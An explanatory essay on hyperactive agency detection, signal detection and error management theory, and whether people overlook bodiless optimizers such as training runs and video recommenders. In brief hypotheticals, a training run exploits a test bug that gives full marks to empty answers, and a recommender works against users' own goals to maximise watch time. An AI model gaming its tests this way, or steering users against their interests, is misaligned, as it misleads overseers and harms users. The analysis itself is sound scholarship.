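# Hyperactive Agency Detection and Whether People Miss Optimizers That Have No Body

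## What agency detection is and what it would mean to miss an optimizer

Agency detection is the capacity to notice that something is an agent, such as an animal or another person, rather than an object that moves only when pushed. Anthropologists and psychologists have argued for decades that humans tend to detect agents that aren't there. People mistake a creaking floorboard for a prowler or believe that someone intended a storm, supposedly because missing a predator was more dangerous for our ancestors than fleeing from the wind. A newer argument is that if this bias responds only to signs of living bodies, people may also make the opposite error and overlook processes that pursue a target without a body, such as the program that ranks videos on a website.

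A woman walking through tall grass hears a rustle a few metres to her left. It may be a big cat or it may be the wind, but she stops, her pulse rises, and she looks for an animal's ears. In an office, an engineer watching a *training run*, the process that repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings to improve its score on an objective, sees a number on the screen go from 0.612 to 0.613. There may be nothing in the grass, while the training run is certainly pushing toward something, may continue for weeks, and will leave behind a system that behaves differently from the one it started with. Yet few people feel alarm at a change in the third decimal place, and the question is whether they are wrong to stay calm.

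### Agents, optimizers and minds

Definitions of "agent" vary with the purpose, and *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) recommends treating agency as several dimensions that biological, social, abstract or artificial systems may have to different degrees. A simple working definition is enough for asking what people miss. An *agent* is a system whose goals explain its behaviour well, because it pursues them and adjusts its actions to reach them. An *optimizer*, which need not be a full agent, is a process that reliably pushes some part of the world toward a target and recovers after a disturbance. A thermostat is an optimizer because it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Wind that piles leaves against a wall is not, because once someone rakes the leaves away, the next wind may carry them anywhere.

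A training run meets the definition of an optimizer. In the usual method, software feeds the model a batch of examples and scores the answers. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the model's settings would have improved the score, shifts all the settings a little in the better direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. If an engineer scrambles some of the settings halfway through, later steps usually bring the score back up. The training run is an *abstract optimizer* because it has no body and no movement that a bystander could see.

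Ranking programs are abstract optimizers too. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook examines a video recommender that its developers train to maximise the time users spend watching. Crook rates it on eight dimensions of agency. It scores high on goal-directedness, meaning it reliably brings about particular states of affairs across varied contexts, and very low on embodiment. It scores little higher on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it. Crook concludes that such systems are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents, so the recommender is clearly an optimizer, but it is doubtful that it is an agent. The case also involves two optimizers that are easy to confuse: the training run, which pushed the program's settings toward a higher reward, and the finished program, which pushes viewers toward longer sessions. A person could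 know all about either one without suspecting the other.

Whether an optimizer has a mind is a separate question. Psychologists usually measure *mind attribution*, or how far people credit something with intention, thought, intelligence or consciousness, by asking for ratings, and a low rating need not be an error. Someone who denies that a recommender thinks or feels, but knows that it works to keep people watching, has not missed the optimizer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a survey of public attitudes, draws a related distinction by warning designers of two separate risks, that people will attribute too little agency to AI systems and that they will attribute too little experience. Describing something in terms of wants and beliefs doesn't establish that it has them, either. People describe many things this way because it is convenient, and *Anthropomorphism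 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a claim that a system really has intentions needs separate support.

An *animate cue* is a perceptible sign of a living thing: a face, limbs, self-started motion, a walking pattern. Something can have such a cue without being an agent, as a doll has a face, and an agent can give almost no cue, like a crocodile lying still in brown water. Scholars who study agency detection don't restrict the term to bodies. *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) lists self-propulsion, body structure and gait among the things the capacity covers, but also goal-directed behaviour and the traces that agents leave in their environment. A footprint is such a trace, and a suspiciously well-chosen list of videos might be another. So the idea that people detect agency only where there is a body is a factual claim about people, and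 it could be false.

Chatbots are a poor test of whether people miss optimizers that have no body. Chatbots have no limbs, but they have names, sometimes voices, and they speak in the first person. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* counts all of these among the cues that make software seem human. If people treat a chatbot as an agent, that tells us little about how they would treat an optimizer without such cues. The training run that produced the chatbot is a better test because it has none of them.

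### Hits, misses and the readiness to say yes

A judgment about whether an agent is present can come out in four ways:

| | Observer says "agent" | Observer says "no agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent present | Hit | Miss |
| Agent absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because a person who shouts "tiger" at every sound never misses a tiger. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the ability to tell when a tiger is there from the willingness to say so. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a version in which the observer has an internal reading on each occasion, such as how much a rustle sounds like an animal. Readings fluctuate even when the source stays the same. They are higher on average when an animal is there, and they form one bell curve for occasions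 with an animal and another for those without. The observer says yes whenever the reading exceeds a cutoff, called the *criterion*. Errors then depend on how much the two curves overlap and on where the criterion sits.

Two numbers capture this. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

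*Response bias*, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, where the two curves cross:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 69% lies to the left of a point half a standard deviation above the middle, so z(69%) is about 0.5, and z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(31%) is about −0.5. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell whether an agent is present. A c of zero means the observer leans toward neither yes nor no, and a lower c means the observer says yes more readily.

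Now let two observers each hear 100 rustles with an animal behind them and 100 without.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69% | 84% |
| False alarms | 31% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| c | −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | −½ (1 + 0) = −0.5 |

Observers A and B have the same d′, so they are equally good at telling animals from wind. B says yes more readily, and so catches 15 more animals than A but also runs from 19 more gusts of wind. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if an agent is present than if it is absent. A says yes when the ratio is above 1. B's cutoff is about 0.6, so B says yes even to some sounds that are more typical of wind than of animals. "Hyperactive" agency detection should refer to this readiness to say yes (a low c), whatever the d′.

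The calculation assumes that both curves are normal and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that simple yes-or-no answers cannot show whether these assumptions hold. If they don't, d′ varies with the bias it should be independent of.

d′ and c distinguish two ways of missing an optimizer. A person might look at various pieces of software, some of which optimize for something, and spot only 31% of the optimizers. If that person also raises false alarms on just 7% of the rest, then d′ is about 1 and c is about 1, meaning the person can tell to some degree but is very reluctant to say yes. If the false alarm rate is also 31%, then d′ is zero and the answers are unrelated to whether the software optimizes. The miss rate is 69% in both cases. A warning label might help the reluctant person, but it would only make the other one say yes more often to everything. The same ambiguity arises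 in factories, where quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in bias, for which managers have found remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Telling the two kinds of miss apart requires counting false alarms, which is impossible in a study that shows people only optimizers.

### Where the idea of a hyperactive detector came from

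The theory began as an explanation of religion. While writing about a modern Japanese religious movement, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie noticed that what it mainly shared with other religions was a humanlike picture of the world. He sketched a general theory in 1980 and developed it at length in *Faces in the Clouds* (Guthrie, 1993), which argues that religion is systematic anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human characteristics to things that are not human. In his account, the habit comes from perception itself. The world is ambiguous, so people have to bet on what they are perceiving, and the sensible bet is on whatever would matter most if it were there, which is usually another person or at least something alive. For example, a hiker may take a boulder for a bear, which is a less dangerous mistake than taking a bear for a boulder.

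Guthrie insists that the habit is involuntary and gives an example from his own life. On the evening his publisher accepted the manuscript, he went out in a downpour to celebrate. As he turned a corner under his umbrella, a horizontal shower hit his legs, and he felt indignant at the unfairness of it before he saw that it came from a lawn sprinkler.

Belief in gods was the natural first target for such a theory because it is widespread and older explanations had trouble with it. One of them, that people invent gods for comfort, doesn't explain why many gods and spirits are terrifying. A perceptual bias could lead people to believe in gods whether or not those gods are comforting. It also requires no special religious faculty, which suited the new field of the cognitive science of religion. *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (Barrett, 2000) describes the field's general approach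 as explaining seemingly extraordinary beliefs by ordinary thinking.

According to Van Leeuwen and van Elk's *Seeking the Supernatural*, Barrett named the mechanism in 2000, when he wrote of a "hyperactive agent detection device". He also widened Guthrie's idea from detecting humans to detecting any self-propelled, goal-directed creature. In 2008, he and Jonathan Lanman changed "agent" to "agency", so that the device, now usually abbreviated HADD, also detected beliefs, desires and intentions. They also split the process into two steps. First, a person senses a presence, for example when a curtain stirs. Then ordinary reasoning about other minds fills in who it is and why it is there, so the person might conclude that a dead grandfather has come for the anniversary.

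The split addresses a weakness that Van Leeuwen and van Elk see in Guthrie's account, which doesn't fully explain how a momentary illusion becomes a lasting belief, but it leaves other questions open. Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, acknowledges the doubts of colleagues who ask why people sometimes attribute a noise in the night to the wind and sometimes to a ghost. He claims only that such experiences help ideas about gods arise and spread. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, go further in their criticism and find no evidence supporting HADD in the almost thirty years since it was proposed.

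This theory is an odd basis for arguing that people overlook things without bodies, since billions of people believe in gods and ghosts, most of which have no bodies. A defender can reply that although the agent detected in HADD may be invisible, the trigger is perceptible, such as a rustle or a moving curtain, and a training run has no such trigger. This reply works only if people detect agents mainly through perception, which Willard and Russell-Wilks deny. They note that people readily credit the weather with humanlike agency although it has none of an agent's physical features, and they propose that people do so while trying to explain events whose causes they do not understand. If they are right, puzzlement could lead people to see agency in software too, even without an animate cue.

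### How much the claim says

Crook uses as an epigraph Chris Fields and Michael Levin's (2022) remark that people are "poor at recognizing intelligence in novel guises". The remark could mean several things. The idea that people miss optimizers has three versions of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker version does not count as evidence for a stronger one.

The weakest version of the claim is that the bias applies only to animate cues. People have a low c for rustles and footsteps, but their extra readiness to infer an agent disappears without such cues. This could be true without anyone making a mistake, since a person with no bias either way about software might judge it quite well by reading how it works or noticing what it keeps doing.

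A bolder version of the claim is that people systematically miss optimizers that lack animate cues. *Under-detection* means missing agents or optimizers of some kind more often than the available evidence warrants. Someone who opens a website for the first time and sees one list of videos has very little evidence of a watch-time objective, so failing to infer one doesn't count as under-detection. To show under-detection, a researcher has to establish that an optimizer was there, that the observer had enough evidence to notice it, and that the observer still missed it more often than that evidence warranted.

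The boldest version adds that these misses do harm. Crook defends this claim for recommenders and compulsive viewing. It requires that users would have come to less harm if they had recognised the system as agential, which Crook calls the most contentious of the conditions on which the argument rests. For example, suppose two people are still watching videos at two in the morning, against their own better judgment. One thinks the list is just a list, and the other wrote the code that ranks it. If they go to bed equally late, the optimizer may well have harmed them both, but the first person's failure to notice it did no additional harm.

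## Error management theory: when false alarms are worth their cost

When a woman stops at a rustle in the grass, the cause is probably the wind. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on how often she is right and how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would do her. *Error management theory* holds that natural selection biased human judgment toward whichever kind of error was reliably less harmful in the ancestral past. The calculation behind the theory is short, and changing one number makes it apply to an optimizer that nobody can see.

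### When to run

Suppose that correct judgments cost nothing, that a false alarm costs F and that a miss costs M. Let p be the probability, once the woman has heard the rustle, that a predator made it. If she runs, she wastes F whenever there is no predator, so running costs her (1 − p) × F on average. Staying costs her p × M on average. Running is the cheaper policy when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

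p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

The left side is the *odds* of a predator, the probability that one is there divided by the probability that none is. She should raise the alarm when the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a pointless dash costs 1 unit and a missed predator costs 100, she should run whenever the odds are better than 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1%. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) calculates a threshold of exactly 1% for a flight that burns 100 calories and a lion attack that costs 10,000. His figure is slightly higher because he also counts the calories burned in fleeing when the lion is real.

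The rarer predators are, the more catlike a sound must be before she should run. The odds that a predator is there after she hears the sound equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If predators cause 1 rustle in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999, and it takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 to raise them to 1 to 100. She should therefore run if the sound is at least ten times as probable with a predator there as without one, and ignore anything weaker. Among 101 sounds that only just meet this standard, one comes from a predator, so roughly 99% of alarms at the threshold are false. She still breaks even, because 100 wasted dashes do as much harm as the single attack she avoids would have done. Nesse writes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of sounds at the threshold. She also runs from clearer sounds, and is right about those more often.

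Despite her many false alarms, this woman is not hyperactive in the sense of having a low c. She requires a likelihood ratio of 10 before she runs, while an unbiased observer would run at anything above 1. The rarity of predators raises her threshold 999-fold and the severity of a miss lowers it only 100-fold, so on balance she is reluctant to say yes. Her c would drop below zero only if a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Almost any detector of rare things produces mostly false alarms, so a high proportion of them does not show that a detector is oversensitive.

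The rule also assumes that fleeing does the same harm each time. But an animal that has already fled fifty times today may be too hungry to flee again. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), which models animals that listen to other species' alarms, treats such dwindling energy reserves as a departure from the standard calculation.

### When the evidence is the same either way

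Suppose the woman now looks at lists of recommended videos. One list in 1,000 comes from a program that optimizes for watch time, and she can't tell these lists from the others. What she sees is equally likely with or without an optimizer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of an optimizer stay at 1 to 999. A false alarm still costs her 1 and a miss 100, so she would raise the alarm only if the odds reached 1 to 100. They never do, so she misses every optimizer.

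Making a miss worse doesn't change her answers until it is over 999 times as bad as a false alarm. She then raises the alarm at every list, so she catches every optimizer, but nobody can tell from her alarm which lists have one behind them. Changing how common optimizers are has the same all-or-nothing effect. If they produced half of all lists, the odds would be even, and she would say yes to every list even with misses and false alarms only as bad as they were originally.

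Being more willing to say yes cannot make up for evidence that does not distinguish predators from other causes of a rustle. The table applies the rule to a million rustles, 1,000 of them made by predators, with costs of 1 and 100 and the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory. In each row the listener uses the best possible threshold.

| How well the sounds discriminate (d′) | Predators caught | False alarms | Total cost |
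|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 36 | about 2,500 | about 99,000 |
| 3 | 768 | about 11,700 | about 34,900 |

Compared with ignoring every sound, listening reduces her losses by about 1% at a d′ of 1 and about 65% at a d′ of 3, with the same predators and the same loss from each outcome.

Poor evidence should therefore not automatically produce false alarms. When Szymanek and colleagues made walking figures harder to see, participants missed more agents instead of imagining more. This result fits poorly with a detector that slight evidence can trigger, but it is consistent with the decision rule wherever a miss is not especially harmful.

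Learning what to look for can make up for weak evidence. Suppose the woman discovers that 50% of lists optimized for watch time shift overnight toward whatever she lingered on the day before, compared with 5% of other lists. Such a shift now gives her a likelihood ratio of 10, which just clears her unchanged threshold.

Evolution can also improve discrimination, the ability to tell real threats from false ones, but sense organs use energy. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model an animal, such as a jellyfish, that can evolve both a sharper sense organ and a readier escape response. An animal can save the energy by following a blanket policy, such as swimming briskly all the time in case something is hunting it. In the model, the bias toward fleeing depends on the difference between the harm from a missed threat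 and the harm from a false alarm, while investment in discrimination depends on their sum. Each harm is weighted by how often the animal is in a situation where it could make that error. A deadly predator raises both the difference and the sum, which Turner, Morgan and Griffiths use to explain why animals with excellent senses still flee at very little provocation.

### From courtship to Pascal's wager

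Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, first stated the theory in full and tested it on dating. They reasoned that an ancestral man lost more by overlooking a willing partner than by courting an unwilling one, whereas an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then deserted her than by doubting a sincere one. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest and that women would underestimate men's commitment. In their second study, 289 students rated how strongly acts such as holding hands would indicate interest in sex or in a committed relationship, on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, men rated women's interest in sex at 1.02, while women rated their own at 0.13. Women rated men's interest in a committed relationship at 1.21, while men rated their own at 1.65.

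People may misreport their own intentions, so Haselton and Buss also asked each sex about its own members in general, and both biases still appeared. They had also predicted that a man would not overestimate his sister's sexual interest, because he had nothing to gain from that error. Men rated their sisters much lower than other women. But the gap between brothers and other men was even larger in women's ratings, which the theory had not predicted, so people may just dislike thinking about their siblings' sexual interest.

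Haselton and Nettle (2006) introduced the general form of the theory's decision rule in *The Paranoid Optimist*. In their example, a person sees something that could be a snake or a stick, and sticks are nine times as common. If overlooking a snake is 50 times as harmful as dodging a stick, the person should dodge even when the evidence is five times as typical of sticks. If snakes are rare and fairly harmless, the best policy favors assuming the object is a stick. Haselton and Nettle say that it also matters how well the evidence distinguishes snakes from sticks, but they do not explore this, so they do not consider evidence that is equally typical of both (a likelihood ratio of 1).

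They sort the biases they collect into three overlapping classes: protective biases in perception and learning, biases in judging other people, and biases about oneself. The table gives examples of each.

| Bias | The cheaper error | The costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing an approaching sound as closer than it is | Getting ready too early | A collision |
| Avoiding a food after one bout of sickness | Giving up a safe food | Eating poison |
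| Suspecting that somebody caused an unexplained change | Watching for a person who isn't there | Overlooking a rival or an enemy |
| Taking an unreturned phone call as a snub | Strained friendships | Missing real hostility in a new group |
| Overrating one's control over events | Wasted effort | Giving up when effort would have worked |

Agency detection is the third row. Haselton and Nettle take it from Guthrie, whose example is an improbably neat arrangement of twigs. A person who finds it does better to suspect that someone has been there than to walk on. Twigs have no face and do not move, so in this version of the theory a trace alone can trigger the bias, as long as a dangerous person might have left it.

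People with this kind of bias can still be good judges. The men and women Haselton and Buss studied agreed closely about which signals showed more interest and which showed less, with correlations above 0.90, even though the men's estimates were too high overall. Haselton and Nettle expect selection to produce both accuracy and bias when telling two situations apart matters a great deal and one error does more harm than the other.

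Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, extend the claim to most if not all psychological biases. They list similar arguments from several fields, mostly made without citing one another. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should bet on God because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving would be so bad. Biologists showed with a model that animals that overestimate the risk of predators die less often than those that judge it correctly. A political scientist argued that a state does better to mistakenly arm against a peaceful neighbour than to mistakenly trust an aggressive one. Johnson and colleagues reason that two errors have almost never been equally harmful throughout evolutionary history, so some bias should be the norm.

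The breadth of this claim is also a weakness. If one of two errors is always somewhat worse than the other, a researcher who has already found a bias can nearly always name a worse error that it avoids. Predictions made in advance, such as women's scepticism about commitment, are more persuasive. The argument that agency detection avoids the worse error is weaker, because it explains a habit that Guthrie had already noticed.

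### Running without believing

Under the decision rule, the woman can be right to run without believing that there is a predator. At the threshold, she can be 99% sure that the sound was wind and still be right to go. This distinction is central to McKay and Efferson's criticism in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). They imagine a film star who will approach a woman in a bar if he sees a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time, so his behaviour looks deluded even though his beliefs are accurate.

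McKay and Efferson therefore separate biased behaviour, in which one kind of error outnumbers the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. If one error is worse than the other, that is enough to explain biased behaviour. They argue that if error management theory went no further, it would be a version of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choosing under risk. Its new claim is that evolution distorted belief itself, which the difference between the errors is not enough to explain. Someone who hears a rock tumbling toward her does best to estimate its arrival correctly and then jump early. A distorted estimate is useful only if something prevents her from having a correct one.

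The theory has to supply that constraint. Johnson and colleagues suggest that our ancestors rarely had good statistics about predators, that brains have limited capacity for calculation, and that a crude bias may work faster, use less energy or be easier for selection to build from existing machinery. These constraints are plausible, but that is not yet evidence that a particular belief is distorted. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with the common view in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many specialised modules. If the modules work independently, selection could have perfected each one separately, unless the necessary circuitry required too many resources.

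We can't tell what people believe just by watching them run. The woman might overestimate the chance of a predator, exaggerate how bad an attack would be, or wrongly suppose that she is in a place where attacks happen. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that increasing any of the corresponding beliefs makes the cautious choice more likely, so many different combinations of beliefs could make her run. This gap between behavior and belief is a serious problem for a theory of religion, because a woman who runs while thinking "probably the wind" does not come home believing in a ghost. It also matters for under-detection, because an engineer who stays calm during a training run may know that it is optimizing and see no use in alarm.

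Ten years later, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to separate the effect of present costs from that of an evolved bias. They had 670 people in Zurich guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state was red one time in three, and each person received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both errors cost 6 Swiss francs, and in others missing red cost 12. With equal costs, a person working alone who follows the decision rule should guess blue even after a red hint, because the odds of red are then only 3 to 4. When missing red costs double, the odds need only exceed 1 to 2, so the same person should follow the hint.

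Participants did guess red far more often when missing it cost more. Efferson and his co-authors also tried to set off hyperactive agency detection by changing some of the instructions for the red state from "Your income falls" to "We will punish you", but this had no detectable effect. That result counts only slightly against an evolved bias, since a sentence about who takes the money is a much weaker cue than a rustle in the dark. But the experiment shows how easily the costs people face now produce false alarms, even in people with no special reason to suspect an agent.

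### Things that never cost our ancestors anything

Haselton and Nettle expect a bias to evolve only where judgments were uncertain, where the problem recurred and affected survival or reproduction over evolutionary time, and where one error was reliably more harmful than the other. Judgments about training runs today meet only the first condition. The theory therefore predicts neither an evolved readiness to notice training runs nor an evolved reluctance, which would need its own history of harmful false alarms. This evolutionary argument supports only the weakest version of the claim that people miss optimizers, which is that the bias toward detecting agents doesn't extend to them.

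Research on fear fits the idea that old dangers matter more than new ones. People learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than they need to fear guns, cars or electrical outlets, although Haselton and Nettle point out that the modern objects are now much more dangerous. In experiments they describe, people who saw pictures and received electric shocks overestimated how often the shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of damaged outlets. However, these studies concern fear, and a person can know that cars kill without being afraid of them.

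An old bias can also respond to a new object. Haselton and Nettle describe an experiment in which people watched someone fill two bottles from the same box of sugar. They preferred the bottle labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". The printed name of a poison put them off, even though our ancestors never read chemical labels. Something similar could happen with software. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a rustle in the grass to explain why people see too much agency in language models. The argument is much less convincing for a training run, which doesn't speak in the first person as a chatbot does.

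How widely the old bias applies depends on what the proposed detector responds to. *Religion and Morality*, a research review, distinguishes a narrow conception, in which the detector perceives agents in ambiguous shapes and sounds, from a broader one, in which people also attribute patterns and unexplained events to agents' activity. A suspiciously apt list of videos should not trigger the detector on the narrow conception, but on the broader one it could, much as the twigs do. Even then, the viewer might suspect that somebody was spying on her and never think of a ranking program, because the ancestral danger was a hidden person.

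In the model of Turner and his co-authors, bias depends on the difference in harm between the two kinds of error, and discrimination depends on the sum. This suggests that selection would have produced neither for something that never harmed our ancestors. People would then have no evolved bias about abstract optimizers and no evolved skill at spotting them, and would have to rely on what they learn.

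Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, argues that people are well equipped for such learning. He accepts that people inherit biases in perception and in reactions such as disgust. But he thinks that biases in belief or doubt about things the senses cannot adequately reveal, such as whether a man is honest, come from experience and culture. He argues that people inherit an ability to raise or lower their standard of evidence as they learn how harmful different errors are. His main evidence is that these biases vary with people's circumstances. For instance, women past menopause do not show the scepticism about men's commitment that Haselton and Buss reported.

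The bias behind that pattern could still be inherited, because an evolved bias can respond to circumstances. Haselton and Nettle expect this, and cite studies in which darkness strengthened stereotypes of other groups as violent. Still, if Fox is even partly right, people's standards of evidence for optimizers can change. An engineer whose last training run produced a model that scored well by exploiting a bug in the test will probably be quicker to suspect the next model. Her suspicion will help only if she also learns which measurements differ when a model is exploiting a bug.

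## The philosophical arguments for under-detection and for over-detection

If natural selection left people with no bias about training runs, an argument that people miss them cannot rest on an evolved bias. Crook claims instead that current AI systems mostly lack the features by which people recognise agents but have others that make an agent hard to deal with. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, argues that philosophers who write about AI make the opposite error and detect agents in systems that are not agents.

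### Recognising an agent and coping with one

Philosophers who write about agency tend to focus on plans and reasons, biologists on self-maintenance, and AI researchers on perception and learning. Crook merges the overlapping terms into eight dimensions and uses them to rate the video recommender, his example of a typical current system.

| Dimension | Meaning | Role in the argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
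| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Recognition | Very low |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt from outside | Recognition | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier actions with later ones | Recognition | Low to moderate |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results in varied contexts | Recognition and difficulty | High |
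| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | Difficulty | High |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Difficulty | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Changing behaviour with context | Difficulty | Moderate to high |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | None | Very low |

Crook uses "recognition" to mean a fast, unconscious classification that people make before forming any opinion. He draws on research with infants and adults suggesting that some combination of a body, self-started motion, goal-directed behaviour and persistence over time usually triggers it.

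Difficulty is how hard an agent is to cope with once someone has noticed it. A runner who meets a growling dog may slow down or choose another road, and she has coped with the dog if she still gets her run. The dog's body makes it both easy to notice and dangerous. But other people are hard to deal with partly because they learn quickly, adapt and pursue their goals effectively, and an onlooker can't see these abilities directly.

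In people and other animals, the visible and hidden properties occur together. Anything clever enough to outwit the runner also has a body she can see. According to Crook, current AI systems have the hidden properties without the visible ones, so a person can spend hours with a system that works against her and never feel the wariness she would feel toward the dog.

A system works against a person, or is *adversarial* to her, if it behaves as though it were maximising some measure that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals she has chosen on reflection, such as staying healthy. A system can be adversarial without anyone intending it. Crook needs the idea of higher-order goals because some economists infer what people prefer from whatever they do, and on that view nobody who acts freely ever acts against her own interests.

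He then sets four conditions for saying that a failure to recognise an AI system helps explain a harm:

1. The person comes to harm by acting against her higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system is adversarial to her in the sense just defined.
3. She would have come to less harm, or none, if the system had lacked its agential properties, such as learning and goal-directedness.
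4. She would have come to less harm, or none, if she had recognised the system as agential.

Because the definition of "adversarial" concerns only behaviour, it can cover a training run. Suppose a bug in a test gives full marks to empty answers. The training run pushes the model toward empty answers, and the score keeps rising only while the engineer leaves the bug in place, which she does not want to do. The first three conditions could easily hold. The fourth is that she would have found the bug sooner if she had thought of the training run as something like an agent, and it is much less obvious that this is true.

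Crook admits that the fourth condition needs testing. His evidence comes from studies in which the way researchers described a system changed how people responded. He calls this evidence merely suggestive. It doesn't show that people who recognise a system as agential protect themselves better. He predicts that they do, and proposes that if experiments confirm this, the law could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agential system.

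### A property on both lists

Goal-directedness appears in both roles, which is a weak point in the argument. Crook concludes that people should fail to recognise current AI systems because these systems score poorly on the four dimensions that trigger recognition. But he rates the recommender poorly on only three of them, and high on goal-directedness. His argument therefore works only if people don't perceive the recommender's goal-directedness, or if perceiving it doesn't trigger recognition.

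People might miss an optimizer that has no body for two different reasons. Perhaps they need a combination of cues to detect an agent, so that someone could watch a program steer toward the same result again and again and still not register an agent, because nothing moved. That would be under-detection, since she would be ignoring evidence in front of her. Or perhaps goal-directedness alone would be enough, but people can't see it. A target such as watch time may be plain in the records of a million users and invisible in the few lists of recommendations that one user sees, and missing it there would not count as under-detection.

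A different choice of dimensions might not remove the problem, and Crook expects any reasonable list to show the same split between recognition and difficulty. Leonard Dung's rival list, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) summarises, includes planning. An opponent who plans is harder to beat and also easy to recognise as an agent once the plan shows.

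Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, reviews infant experiments that bear on whether goal-directed behavior alone is enough for an observer to see an agent. In one, babies of six and a half months watched a plain rectangular block go around an obstacle to reach a target. Some saw it always take the same path, and others saw it use two equally efficient paths. The block then made a detour for no reason. Only the babies who had seen it vary its path were surprised, judging by how long they looked, which suggests that they took it for something trying to reach the target even though it had no face. But self-propulsion alone isn't enough to make babies see an agent, even at 18 months.

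So the babies seem to have treated the block as an agent because it reached one target by different routes, which is close to the definition of an optimizer. This counts against the view that people respond only to faces and limbs. However, the block moved in plain sight, unlike a training run.

Crook cites the same paper in support of his account of recognition, but another part of it is even more awkward for that account. Fields proposes that the bias toward agents comes from the ordinary task of keeping track of objects. If a cup is on the table at night and on the shelf in the morning, a person has to suppose that something moved it in order to see it as the same cup. Infants assume by default that an agent caused a change they did not witness. People learn to infer mechanical causes later, and doing so takes more effort. That would explain why even professional physical scientists, when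 rushed, accept explanations of natural phenomena in terms of purposes.

If Fields is right, people infer agents behind changes they didn't see happen, even without an animate cue, so they would infer one behind a list of videos that has changed since yesterday. They could still infer the wrong agent, such as an employee who picks the videos. His model, which still needs the tests he describes, also suggests a reason Crook doesn't consider for experts to miss an optimizer. An engineer has learned to explain by a mechanism what a child would explain by an agent. She can explain every step of a training run as arithmetic and may look no further, even though the arithmetic moves the system toward a target.

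People also seem to credit machines with agency in their considered opinions. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026), research on how people perceive minds finds that they typically grant machines some capacity to plan and act but deny them the capacity to feel. Crook can keep his premise by replying that he means unconscious classification. But surveys of opinion can then neither support nor refute it, and he has to explain why a considered opinion isn't enough to make people careful, when drivers slow down for speed cameras without taking them for living things.

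### Intelligence in unfamiliar spaces

The remark that Crook uses as his epigraph belongs to a broader theory about biology. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, hold that people are good at recognising agency in the three-dimensional world of moving bodies and in the world of social relations, but poor at it everywhere else. A *space*, in their sense, is any collection of possible states with a measure of how far apart the states are. A room is a space of positions. The possible patterns of gene activity in an animal also form a space, in which each point specifies how active every gene is. Fields and Levin define intelligence as skill at reaching a preferred region of any such space despite obstacles.

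One of Fields and Levin's examples is a planarian flatworm placed in a barium solution. Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, and nerve tissue that cannot regulate its ions breaks down, so the worm soon loses its head. If it stays in the solution, it grows a new head that barium does not harm. Fields and Levin find this remarkable because flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so they have had no occasion to evolve a specific response to it. The worm's cells are also replaced too slowly for it to adapt as bacteria do, through random changes that produce a rare survivor whose descendants take over.

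For *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) placed 50 worms in barium, each in its own dish. Some died, but most lost their heads and grew new ones. After 23 days the researchers collected 12 worms with regrown heads and compared their gene activity with that of undisturbed worms from plain water. Of 39,721 genes, 69 had become significantly more active and 63 significantly less active.

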